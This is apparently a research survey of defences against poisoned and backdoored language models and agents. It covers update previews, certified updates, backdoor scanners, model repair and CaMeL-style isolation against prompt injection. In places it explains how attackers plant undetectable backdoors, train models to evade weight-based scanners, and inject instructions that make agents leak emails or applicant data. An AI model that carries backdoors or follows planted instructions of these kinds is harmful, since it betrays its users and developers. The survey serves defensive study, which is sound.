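Suppose a model's response to a trigger is the sum of two parameters, *A* in the main network and *B* in the removable block. Both start at 0, and poisoned examples push their sum towards 1. Ordinary training raises each to 0.5, so removing *B* leaves half the backdoor in place. If a mask keeps *A* at 0 during training, *B* rises to 1, and removing it removes the whole backdoor.

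A defender who could label all the poisoned examples could delete them and would not need gradient routing. Routing can help when only some are labelled. Once *B* has reached 1, the model already fits the unlabelled poisoned examples perfectly, so their gradient is zero and they do not change *A*. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues found in experiments that routing could localise a capability even when they applied it to a limited part of the relevant data. But they knew which capability they wanted to localise, and a defender against poison may not know what the attacker wants to teach. The few labelled examples must also be similar enough to the rest for *B* to fit them all.

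Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each piece of text to a few of many blocks, called experts. *SafeMoE* addresses fine-tuning attacks that make such a model comply with harmful requests. These attacks can work by changing the routing, so that harmful requests no longer reach the experts that produce refusals. The defence penalises any departure from the original model's routing of harmful requests, so it requires the original model to be sound. It cut the harmfulness score of the open model OLMoE from 62.0 to 5.0, with a loss of less than 1% in ordinary performance and 2% more computation. The tests included models with up to 141 billion parameters, far larger than the models in most experiments on poison.

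### Previewing each update

Often the developer cannot be sure that the original model has not been poisoned. In dormant poisoning, an attacker publishes a model that behaves safely until its new owner fine-tunes it on harmless data. The fine-tuning itself brings out the harmful behaviour, so the input needs no trigger. To make such a model, the attacker simulates the owner's fine-tuning in advance and chooses parameters that are safe before fine-tuning and harmful after it.

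Lee, Patil and colleagues extended this attack to agents in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026). Their poisoned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent took the attacker's chosen actions in 1.0% of test cases at release. After 100 training steps on ordinary tool-use data, it did so in 98.7%.

Their defence exploits the attacker's need for concealment. Because the released model must look safe, its own safe responses can serve as a reference. Before fine-tuning, the defender collects 50 sets of three items: a harmful input *x*, the released model's response *y*, and a harmless version *x̃* of the same input, which the model itself writes. If *x* asks the agent to install software from an untrusted link, *x̃* might ask it to open the official download page. Every training step then works like this:

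1. The program calculates the change the training data calls for and applies it to a temporary copy of the model.
2. It measures how likely the copy is to give the response *y* to *x* and to *x̃*, using eight of the 50 sets.
3. If *y* has become less likely for *x*, or more likely for *x̃*, it adds a penalty to the training loss before making the real update.

Let θ₀ be the released model and θ′ the previewed copy, and let ℓ and ℓ̃ be the losses for giving *y* in response to *x* and *x̃*. A low loss means a likely response. For *n* sets, the penalty is

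$$\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_i(\theta')-\ell_i(\theta_0)\big)+\max\big(0,\ \tilde\ell_i(\theta_0)-\tilde\ell_i(\theta')\big)\Big]$$

where μ sets its strength. If the loss for a refusal was 0.2 at release and would rise to 0.5, that set contributes 0.3. If it would fall to 0.1, the set contributes nothing and training goes on as normal. The second term stops the model from learning to refuse everything. The comparison is always with the released model and not with the previous step, so an attacker cannot shift the reference gradually, as in Barreno and colleagues' moving sphere.

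The table gives the share of harmful actions, averaged over two tests for each agent. One of the tests used tools or risks that the attacker had not trained for.

| Poisoned agent | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with previews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion, uses tools | 14.0% | 93.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite 4.2, 8 billion, uses tools | 13.2% | 90.2% | 13.0% |
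| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion, operates a screen | 23.3% | 80.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, operates a screen | 8.3% | 64.5% | 0.0% |

The agents did their ordinary work about as well as after unprotected fine-tuning, with differences of at most 2.4 percentage points. Simpler defences came close in some tests. Mixing the 50 reference examples into the training data reduced the Qwen3 tool agent's harmful actions to 8.0%. Previews had a clearer benefit in chat models. A poisoned Qwen3 chat model refused 44.0% of harmless requests when the examples were mixed into its training data. With previews, it refused 2.0% of harmless requests and complied with only 1.0% of harmful ones.

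A training step with previews took 3.16 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 2.71 to 2.98 for the other defences, and memory use peaked at 32.6 gigabytes. The preview is deliberately rough and uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient. Calculating the exact step took 260 times as much computation and protected the models less well, apparently because the exact step is so small that its effect on the reference examples is hard to see.

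Previews also affect models that were never poisoned. When Lee and colleagues applied them to the unpoisoned chat model, compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning fell from 9.5% to zero. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.6% to 9.6%, and the score on a mathematics test fell from 73.2% to 71.1%.

The reference examples need to be mostly safe. In one test by Lee and colleagues, replacing a quarter of them with harmful ones raised the screen-operating Qwen2.5-VL agent's rate of harmful actions from 6.4% to 20.8%, and replacing half raised it to 49.1%. This is a practical concern because a judge model rated 22% of that agent's original reference responses unsafe. With the same replacements, the tool agent's rate of harmful actions stayed below 10% until all its examples were harmful.

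Lee and colleagues did not test any attack designed to defeat the previews. In one obvious attack, the attacker, who already simulates the owner's fine-tuning, would simulate it with the defence switched on. The attacker could also keep the model safe on inputs like those in the public safety tests that supply the reference examples, and make it harmful elsewhere. All their tests used clean fine-tuning data, so they did not measure how the defence handles poison in that data. The preview might miss a backdoor planted there if none of the 50 reference inputs contained its trigger.

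### Updates with a guarantee

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, replace the preview with a proof. They start from a requirement φ that the developer can measure, such as the error rate on an existing task. An update method *M* is safe if, for every possible new dataset *D′*,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(\theta + M(\theta, D'),\, x,\, y)\big] \le \delta$$

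where the average runs over inputs *x* and labels *y* from the existing task and δ is the highest acceptable error. Because this must hold for every *D′*, it covers data that an attacker has chosen.

The simplest safe method is never to update. To allow some learning, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest region they can find around the current parameters in which every point satisfies the requirement. Training can then produce any update, and if the result falls outside the region, the program moves it to the nearest point inside. Finding the largest region is intractable if it can have any shape, so they restrict the search to simple shapes such as boxes, where methods for bounding a network's outputs can check every point at once.

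Suppose a spam filter adds up the weights of an email's features and blocks the email if the total is at least 1. The weights are 1 for suspicious links, 0.6 for capital letters and 0 for a certain rare word. A test email has links and capitals, so it scores 1.6. The safe box allows weights from 0.7 to 1.3 for links and from 0.3 to 0.9 for capitals, which keeps the email's score at 1 or more. If training on poisoned data would push the links weight to −1, the program moves it back to 0.7, and the filter still blocks the test email.

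The test email does not contain the rare word, so the requirement places no limit on that word's weight. Poison can push the weight to −5. The test email then scores 1.3 and is still blocked, but the same email with the rare word added scores −3.7 and gets through. The proof is still valid even though the filter now has a backdoor. To close this gap, the developer would have to include the trigger in the requirement or limit every weight that could matter. Kearns and Li's limit on malicious errors has the same gap.

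The proof also assumes that the starting model meets the requirement. The developer measures this on a finite sample, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to bound sampling error, gives a margin of about 4.8 percentage points at 99% confidence with 1,000 fresh test examples. To certify an error below 10%, the developer would therefore need a measured bound of about 5% or lower.

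Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small images, on classifying hate speech and on adapting a model to several languages. It kept old skills as well as or better than the usual unproven methods. But it limits what an agent can learn, because an agent that must keep every earlier skill has to stay inside the overlap of all the regions, which can only shrink as the list of skills grows. A company that updates its model every few hours could soon have little room for improvement, unless it relaxes its requirements or recalculates the region from stored data.

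### The methods side by side

| Method | What it assumes | Cost | Results | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Poison forms a separate group within a class, and the defender can limit its amount | Two training runs, and honest data lost with the poison | Removed nearly all poisoned images in most tests | Decoys with correct labels defeat it |
| Anti-backdoor learning | The model learns poison faster than honest data | Accuracy about the same as with clean data | Worked against ten attacks on image classifiers | All ten attacks were older than the defence |
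| Removable block | The backdoor collects in one block | Little change in ordinary answers | Mostly from 100% to 0–10% | None reported |
| Previewed updates | The released model is mostly safe on the reference inputs | Up to 17% more time per step than other defences | From as much as 93.9% to at most 14.2% | None tried |
| Certified updates | The starting model meets a measurable requirement | Less freedom to learn | Proof that the requirement still holds | Covers any new data, but only for the stated requirement |

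The methods were tested against different attacks, so their success rates can't be used to rank them. The filters and anti-backdoor learning deal with poisoned data, while Lee and colleagues' previews deal with a poisoned starting model. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on outside data is exposed to both. It could combine a filter with previews, since they act at different points, but it should test them together against attacks split between stages, such as those of Sanderson and colleagues.

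## Proofs and tests of finding a hidden backdoor after training

A company that downloads a trained model cannot filter its training data, so it can only inspect the model before using it and perhaps try to repair it. Since ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger, the company needs some other sign of a backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some models can contain a backdoor that no inspector with realistic computing power could detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can make a tiny change to any application, for example in the last digits of the amount, and the model will approve it. The two versions of this backdoor differ in what the inspector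 is allowed to see.

The first version works with any model, but the proof covers only an inspector who sends inputs and reads the answers. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a checker to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Even an inspector who could query both the original and the altered model would have no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. An inspector who opened the model might notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, but still could not produce a trigger.

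The second version withstands an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower kind of model, a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The firm runs the training the bank ordered, on the bank's data, and tampers only with the random numbers. It chooses a secret key *k* and draws the vectors $g_i$ so that each product $g_i\cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. A term that was cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81, becomes cos(2π × 0.6), or −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the model's answer flips.

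Telling these vectors from honestly generated random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which underlie much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Unlike the first version, though, this one lets anyone who sees an application before and after the change subtract one from the other to get the key, and then alter any application.

Most networks in use are trained in every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting values would survive such training. Their signature backdoor can be made to survive further training, because they show how to rewrite any network as one of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives the same answers and that gradient descent doesn't change. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) lists two later constructions that extend the second kind of result. One is for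 pretrained image networks. The other, for a class of deep networks, defeats even an inspector with unlimited computing power.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell which models have a backdoor could treat all of them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the defender picks a random number *u* and computes

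$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\;+,\;P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The *u* cancels out. The chance that at least one of the three calls returns a wrong answer is at most about 45%, so a majority vote over many random choices of *u* gives the right answer. An error planted on one particular pair of numbers does no harm, because the defender rarely calls *P* on that pair.

The same method works on a model that predicts a number from *n* features, if the true relationship is close to linear. To get a clean prediction for an input *x*\*, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with *x*\*, queries the model at both, and uses the line through the two predictions to estimate the value at *x*\*. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. This requires no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with *n*.

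The conditions are strict. Inputs must be spread evenly over a known convex region, and the model must be very accurate because extending the line magnifies its errors. To guarantee a prediction within δ of the clean one, the basic version needs a model accurate to δ/(20*n*) on nearly all inputs, where *n* is the number of features. With 1,000 features, the model's error on those inputs can be at most 1/20,000 of the error allowed in the final prediction. Another result produces a whole clean model instead of one prediction at a time, but only if the true function is close to a simple function of yes-or-no features, such as a shallow decision tree, and all combinations of features are equally likely.

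The defender can check the model's accuracy on random examples, but must generally assume that the ground truth has the form the method requires. That assumption may be reasonable for some scientific measurements, but nobody has a comparable description of what a chatbot should write, so the method doesn't yet apply to language models.

### A game that depends on how learnable the model is

Instead of cleaning a model, a defender could check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

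1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an ordinary function *f* from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

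The trigger must be random because an attacker who could see it before choosing *f* could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove it. The defender then could not tell which of the two functions was the original.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination.

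The defender wins by relearning the function. Suppose *d* is 1,000 and the attacker has changed one input in a million. The defender trains many new models, each on about 200,000 random inputs labelled by the suspect function. At least four fifths of these training sets contain no altered input, so most of the new models give the original answer on the trigger. The suspect function gives a different answer, which exposes the trigger. The proof limits the chance of failure to about 1.5%. If *d* is a million instead, the same calculation guarantees nothing better than guessing, and large neural networks are flexible enough to have an even larger *d*.

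A defender with limited computing power can still win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. Defence can also be easier than learning. For example, if the functions are decision trees of moderate size and all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long branch.

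But no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist and that some form of obfuscation can make any two programs with the same behaviour look alike. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every network.

### Why scanners can still work

In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker writes the weights, picks the function or controls the random numbers. An attacker who can only poison training data has much less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but infeasible to reconstruct.

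To plant the backdoor, the attacker has to use labelled examples to teach the model to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that makes the same distinction. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's model couldn't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the input was a trigger if the total, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples each, the attacker and the defender did about equally well, where 50% is guessing:

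| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

The proofs of undetectability are compatible with the successes of scanners. The proofs are about backdoors that someone built directly into a model, while researchers have mostly tested scanners on models that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples. A dishonest supplier of finished models can use either method, so a clean scan does less to rule out a backdoor from such a supplier than one from poisoned data.

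Kaneko's theorem doesn't guarantee that a scan will succeed, either. It assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which someone inspecting an unknown model doesn't have. It also covers only attackers whose secret enters training through the labels, not those who design the inputs around the secret.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Many scanners try to work out the trigger from the model itself. An influential early one, Neural Cleanse from 2019, was made for image classifiers. For each class *t*, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign any image to that class:

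$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\;t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The pattern *p* is what the patch looks like, and the mask *m* determines where it covers the image *x*. The last term penalises large patches. Getting a model to label any picture "cat" normally requires covering much of the picture. If a few pixels in a corner are enough, "cat" is probably a backdoor's target.

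Checking a classifier with ten classes for a backdoor takes ten searches, one for each class a trigger could target. A language model can produce any text, so it has no short list of targets to search. Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to make the search much smaller. Their scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, uses three signals:

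- **Leaked training data.** Poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, they often reproduce whole examples, including the trigger.
- **Unusual processing.** The tokens of a trigger draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The model's output also becomes more predictable.
- **Tolerance for errors.** Part of a trigger is often enough. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

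The scanner collects 510 outputs from the suspect model and picks out recurring pieces of text. It scores each piece by how strongly it produces the unusual processing, then adds the ten highest-scoring pieces to ordinary prompts. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model. The scanner needs the model's weights but doesn't train anything.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

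Thirteen is a small sample, though. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing such a test. If a public site hosts thousands of models and one in 1,000 is poisoned, a scanner that flags 88% of poisoned models and only 1% of clean ones will raise about 11 false alarms for every backdoor it finds.

The insecure-code result also depended on some knowledge of the attack. The search for the trigger was the same in both tests, but the last step measured security holes in one and repeated text in the other. An inspector who doesn't know what kind of harm to expect would have to try many different measurements. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response.

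### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can also be an idea, which people can express in many ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested one such backdoor, which they had trained themselves, and found only weak evidence that the model leaks its poisoned examples. One backdoor is too few to settle the question, but the scanner looks for text that recurs in the outputs, so it would have little to find if a model leaked few poisoned examples.

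Their own detector takes a clean public model and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The prompts don't include the trigger, so the copy never learns the hidden behaviour. The inspector then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for the ones where the models differ most.

In one test, the backdoor responded to people who were obsessed with Harry Potter, but not to ordinary questions about the books. On prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter, the difference between the models was about six standard deviations above normal, which an inspector could notice without guessing the trigger. Across eight models with backdoors, the actual triggers scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal.

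The detector depends on having prompts close in meaning to the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no prompts are close to it in meaning, so an inspector is much less likely to find it with this method. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner works best on those triggers, which is a good reason to use both.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers from a model's internal features, assuming the inspector already knows what the backdoor does. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

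### Reading the weights, and attackers who know the method

Running a suspect model can be risky in itself, at least if it can act on a computer. Khilar's method never runs it. The inspector needs the original model it was fine-tuned from and a handful of clean fine-tuned versions. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the program measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token, and compares this with what is normal:

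$$s(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{s(k)-\mu(k)}{\sigma(k)}$$

Here Δ*W* is the change in a matrix of weights, $x_k$ is the model's internal representation of the token, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of *s* for that token among the clean versions. The comparison with clean versions is needed because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. Without the comparison, the rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78.

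In two small models, each with fewer than 400 million parameters, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Two of Khilar's later attacks on the method reduced its success to zero without weakening the backdoor. One of them penalised the model during training for leaving the traces that the method detects.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar penalty against their own detector, with the opposite result. With the penalty, the Harry Potter backdoor responded to between 13% and 48% of triggers instead of all of them. That is encouraging, but they tried it on only one backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack, though they suggest one in which the attacker trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

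### Blind contests

In nearly all these tests, the people who designed the scanner also planted the backdoors. Scanners tend to do worse when someone else supplies the models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own poisoned models, and both detected fewer backdoors than their designers had reported.

Blind contests avoid this problem because the entrants don't know the answers. In TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, teams submit detectors that the organisers run on models the teams have not seen. According to Khilar, the programme concluded that analysing weights works best on small models when there are clean models to compare them with, and much less well on large, complex models.

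Khilar cites work on poisoned LoRA adapters in which detection also got worse as model size increased. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the detector ranked every poisoned adapter above every clean one. With a model of 7 billion, it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The Trojan Detection Challenge set entrants a harder task, which was to find the triggers when given the planted outputs. Khilar reports that searches guided by the model's gradients achieved a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random. These contests came before the scanners of 2026, whose results all come from their designers' own tests.

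### Repairing a finished model

Once an inspector has found signs of a trigger, deleting whatever part of the model responds to it may not remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, and activating some of them caused it without any trigger.

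Khilar also found that the weights that reveal a trigger can have little control over the backdoor. Resetting all of them to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

The signal that does control the behaviour may also be hard to recognise. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a similar backdoor, planted during pretraining, through an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the signal travelled separately from the activity that normally tracks which language the model is writing, so a defender who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed it.

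*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to weaken a hidden backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanism, removing the known one should also weaken the unknown one.

To check this, they measured how each trigger changed a model's internal activity, focusing on backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a style of writing, the similarity was still often 0.6 to 0.8.

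Iwahana and colleagues planted the known backdoor with 200 examples and removed it with another 200. They report that this substantially reduced the success of the unknown backdoor while keeping the model useful. However, the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do. Planting and removing a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers may do little about one that makes an agent leak passwords. Clean preference training similarly removed some backdoors and left others intact.

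Another defence removes the neurons the backdoor depends on. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal activity resemble its activity on a harmless one, which would explain why the model no longer refuses. The backdoors also responded to words other than the original trigger, so blocking the trigger alone would not have been enough.

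*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training the poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger, which the defender can then use to repair the model. Developers who set up a removable block during training have the simpler option of removing it, but a finished model bought by a company may not contain such a block.

It is hard to confirm that any of these repairs worked. In *Sleeper Agents*, training a model on prompts that provoked its bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect instead of removing it. A repaired model that no longer responds to the known trigger may therefore still respond to a more exact version of it, or to a second trigger that nobody has found.

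## Tests of isolating the learner from untrusted input

Developers can seldom be sure they have repaired a poisoned model, so it is safer to keep an attacker's text away from anything it could change. Under isolation, an AI system may read untrusted text, but that text may not determine what the system does, stores or learns. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes a similar goal for agents, which is to prevent untrusted data from influencing tool calls, memory updates and other state changes without authorisation. The rule depends on where a text came from, so the defender doesn't have to recognise an attack.

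Engineers can apply isolation to an agent by separating the part that reads untrusted input from the part that acts. They can also isolate the agent's memory and the training process. Most of the tests concern designs that separate reading from acting, which researchers built to stop prompt injection. These designs may not also stop attacks on learning.

### Two models and a controller

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes, which other people can edit. An ordinary agent reads the notes together with the user's request, so an attacker could add an instruction to forward all the user's email.

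Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them under variable names:

1. The privileged model asks for the notes. The controller fetches them and stores them as NOTES.
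2. The privileged model asks for the document's name and Bob's address. The controller gives NOTES to the quarantined model and stores its answers as DOCUMENT and ADDRESS.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to send DOCUMENT to ADDRESS.

The privileged model only handles the variable names, so it cannot follow instructions in the attacker's line. Willison allows one exception, for answers, such as a category, that the controller can check against a fixed list.

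Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The pattern also has a flaw that Willison didn't notice at the time. If the attacker replaces Bob's address in the notes, every step still runs as planned, but the document goes to the attacker.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, addressed this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write the whole plan as a short program before anyone opens the notes. A special interpreter then runs the program and tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the process with a similar email task. For Bob's document,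 it would go like this:

1. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted.
2. The quarantined model extracts the name and the address. The address must have the form of an email address, and both values inherit the untrusted tag.
3. The interpreter fetches the document.
4. Before sending it, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

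The attacker can still change the address, but cannot add a step to the program and cannot get the document sent to a stranger without the user's approval. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, though, and Willison worries that users who are asked for approval too often will start agreeing to everything.

### How well it works and what it costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel) and 35 harmful goals that an attacker tries to get the agent to carry out. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that only two injections succeeded in the CaMeL team's own evaluation. One was a false positive, because the agent had only quoted a hotel review containing the text that the benchmark counts as a success.

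AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, which makes a defence look better than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each injection up to six times, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. CaMeL was still the most effective of ten defences overall, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimate that defences of this type stop agents completing up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, its policy checks blocked every attack but halved the number of tasks completed. CaMeL also takes longer to run because it may have to write a long program, correct errors in it and call the quarantined model several times (*ToolFence*, 2026).

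Kolluri and colleagues consider part of this comparison unfair because the unprotected agent in such tests acts without asking the user, whereas real products often ask before any important action. Their own agent takes the policies into account when it plans. Without any human approvals, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, an earlier system that also tracks where data comes from.

Some requests leave the choice of action to the untrusted text, as in "read this file and follow its instructions". When Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the standard attack succeeded on 87.5% of such requests, compared with 43.3% of requests that fully specified what to do. In two of Garby and colleagues' trials of CaMeL with the policy checks off, the privileged model responded to such a request by writing a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, so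 the attacker regained control. If the user has asked the agent to obey a file, the agent cannot tell from the file's source whether its instructions are the ones the user expected.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might set a flag to "rich" and change it only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, so the flag never gets a "secret" tag even though it reveals the balance. This is a reason to doubt claims of a complete guarantee, but it is not easy to exploit, because the attacker needs a program with the right structure and the privileged model writes the program without seeing the attacker's text.

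### Several agents working together

A group of agents can still be hijacked when each one is protected separately. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL. The first agent and the coordinator safely handled an instruction planted in the database as untrusted data. But the coordinator included that data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the coordinator as its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction as part of the request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

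Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks per model. The attack success rates were:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
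| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, so the test is a poor measure of how much protection CaMeL adds for them. Stronger adaptive attacks might measure it better. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Isolation may therefore reduce task success less as models get better at planning without seeing the data.

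### Which attacks on learning this stops

None of these experiments measured learning. The following answers are inferences from CaMeL's design:

| Attack | Does CaMeL stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A web page tells the agent to save a harmful memory | Yes, if the agent saves only through its plan | The page cannot add a step |
| A web page makes a teacher agent produce harmful training records | Largely | The teacher does not follow the page, so its records contain no harmful action to imitate |
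| A public library offers skills with malicious code | Only if the privileged model cannot read the library | A model that reads the code may copy it |
| A user's questions plant bad memories, as in MINJA | No | CaMeL trusts the user |
| True experiences teach a wrong general rule | No | There is no instruction to block |
| The model has a backdoor, with the trigger in an email or web page | Often | The privileged model never sees the trigger |
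| The model has a backdoor, with the trigger in the user's request | No | The privileged model writes the harmful step itself |

CaMeL thus protects learning only when the attacker must first hijack an action. It also offers some protection against undiscovered backdoors if the trigger arrives in untrusted text. A quarantined model with a backdoor has no tools to act with, though it could still return false values.

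Memory creates the same problem as a group of agents, because a saved note is a message that the agent reads later. Many systems add retrieved memories to the next request. If the privileged model reads them there, text saved from an untrusted web page becomes part of its trusted instructions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that poisoned memories often look like valid facts or past experiences and contain no command, and argues that defences must therefore control what the agent writes to memory.

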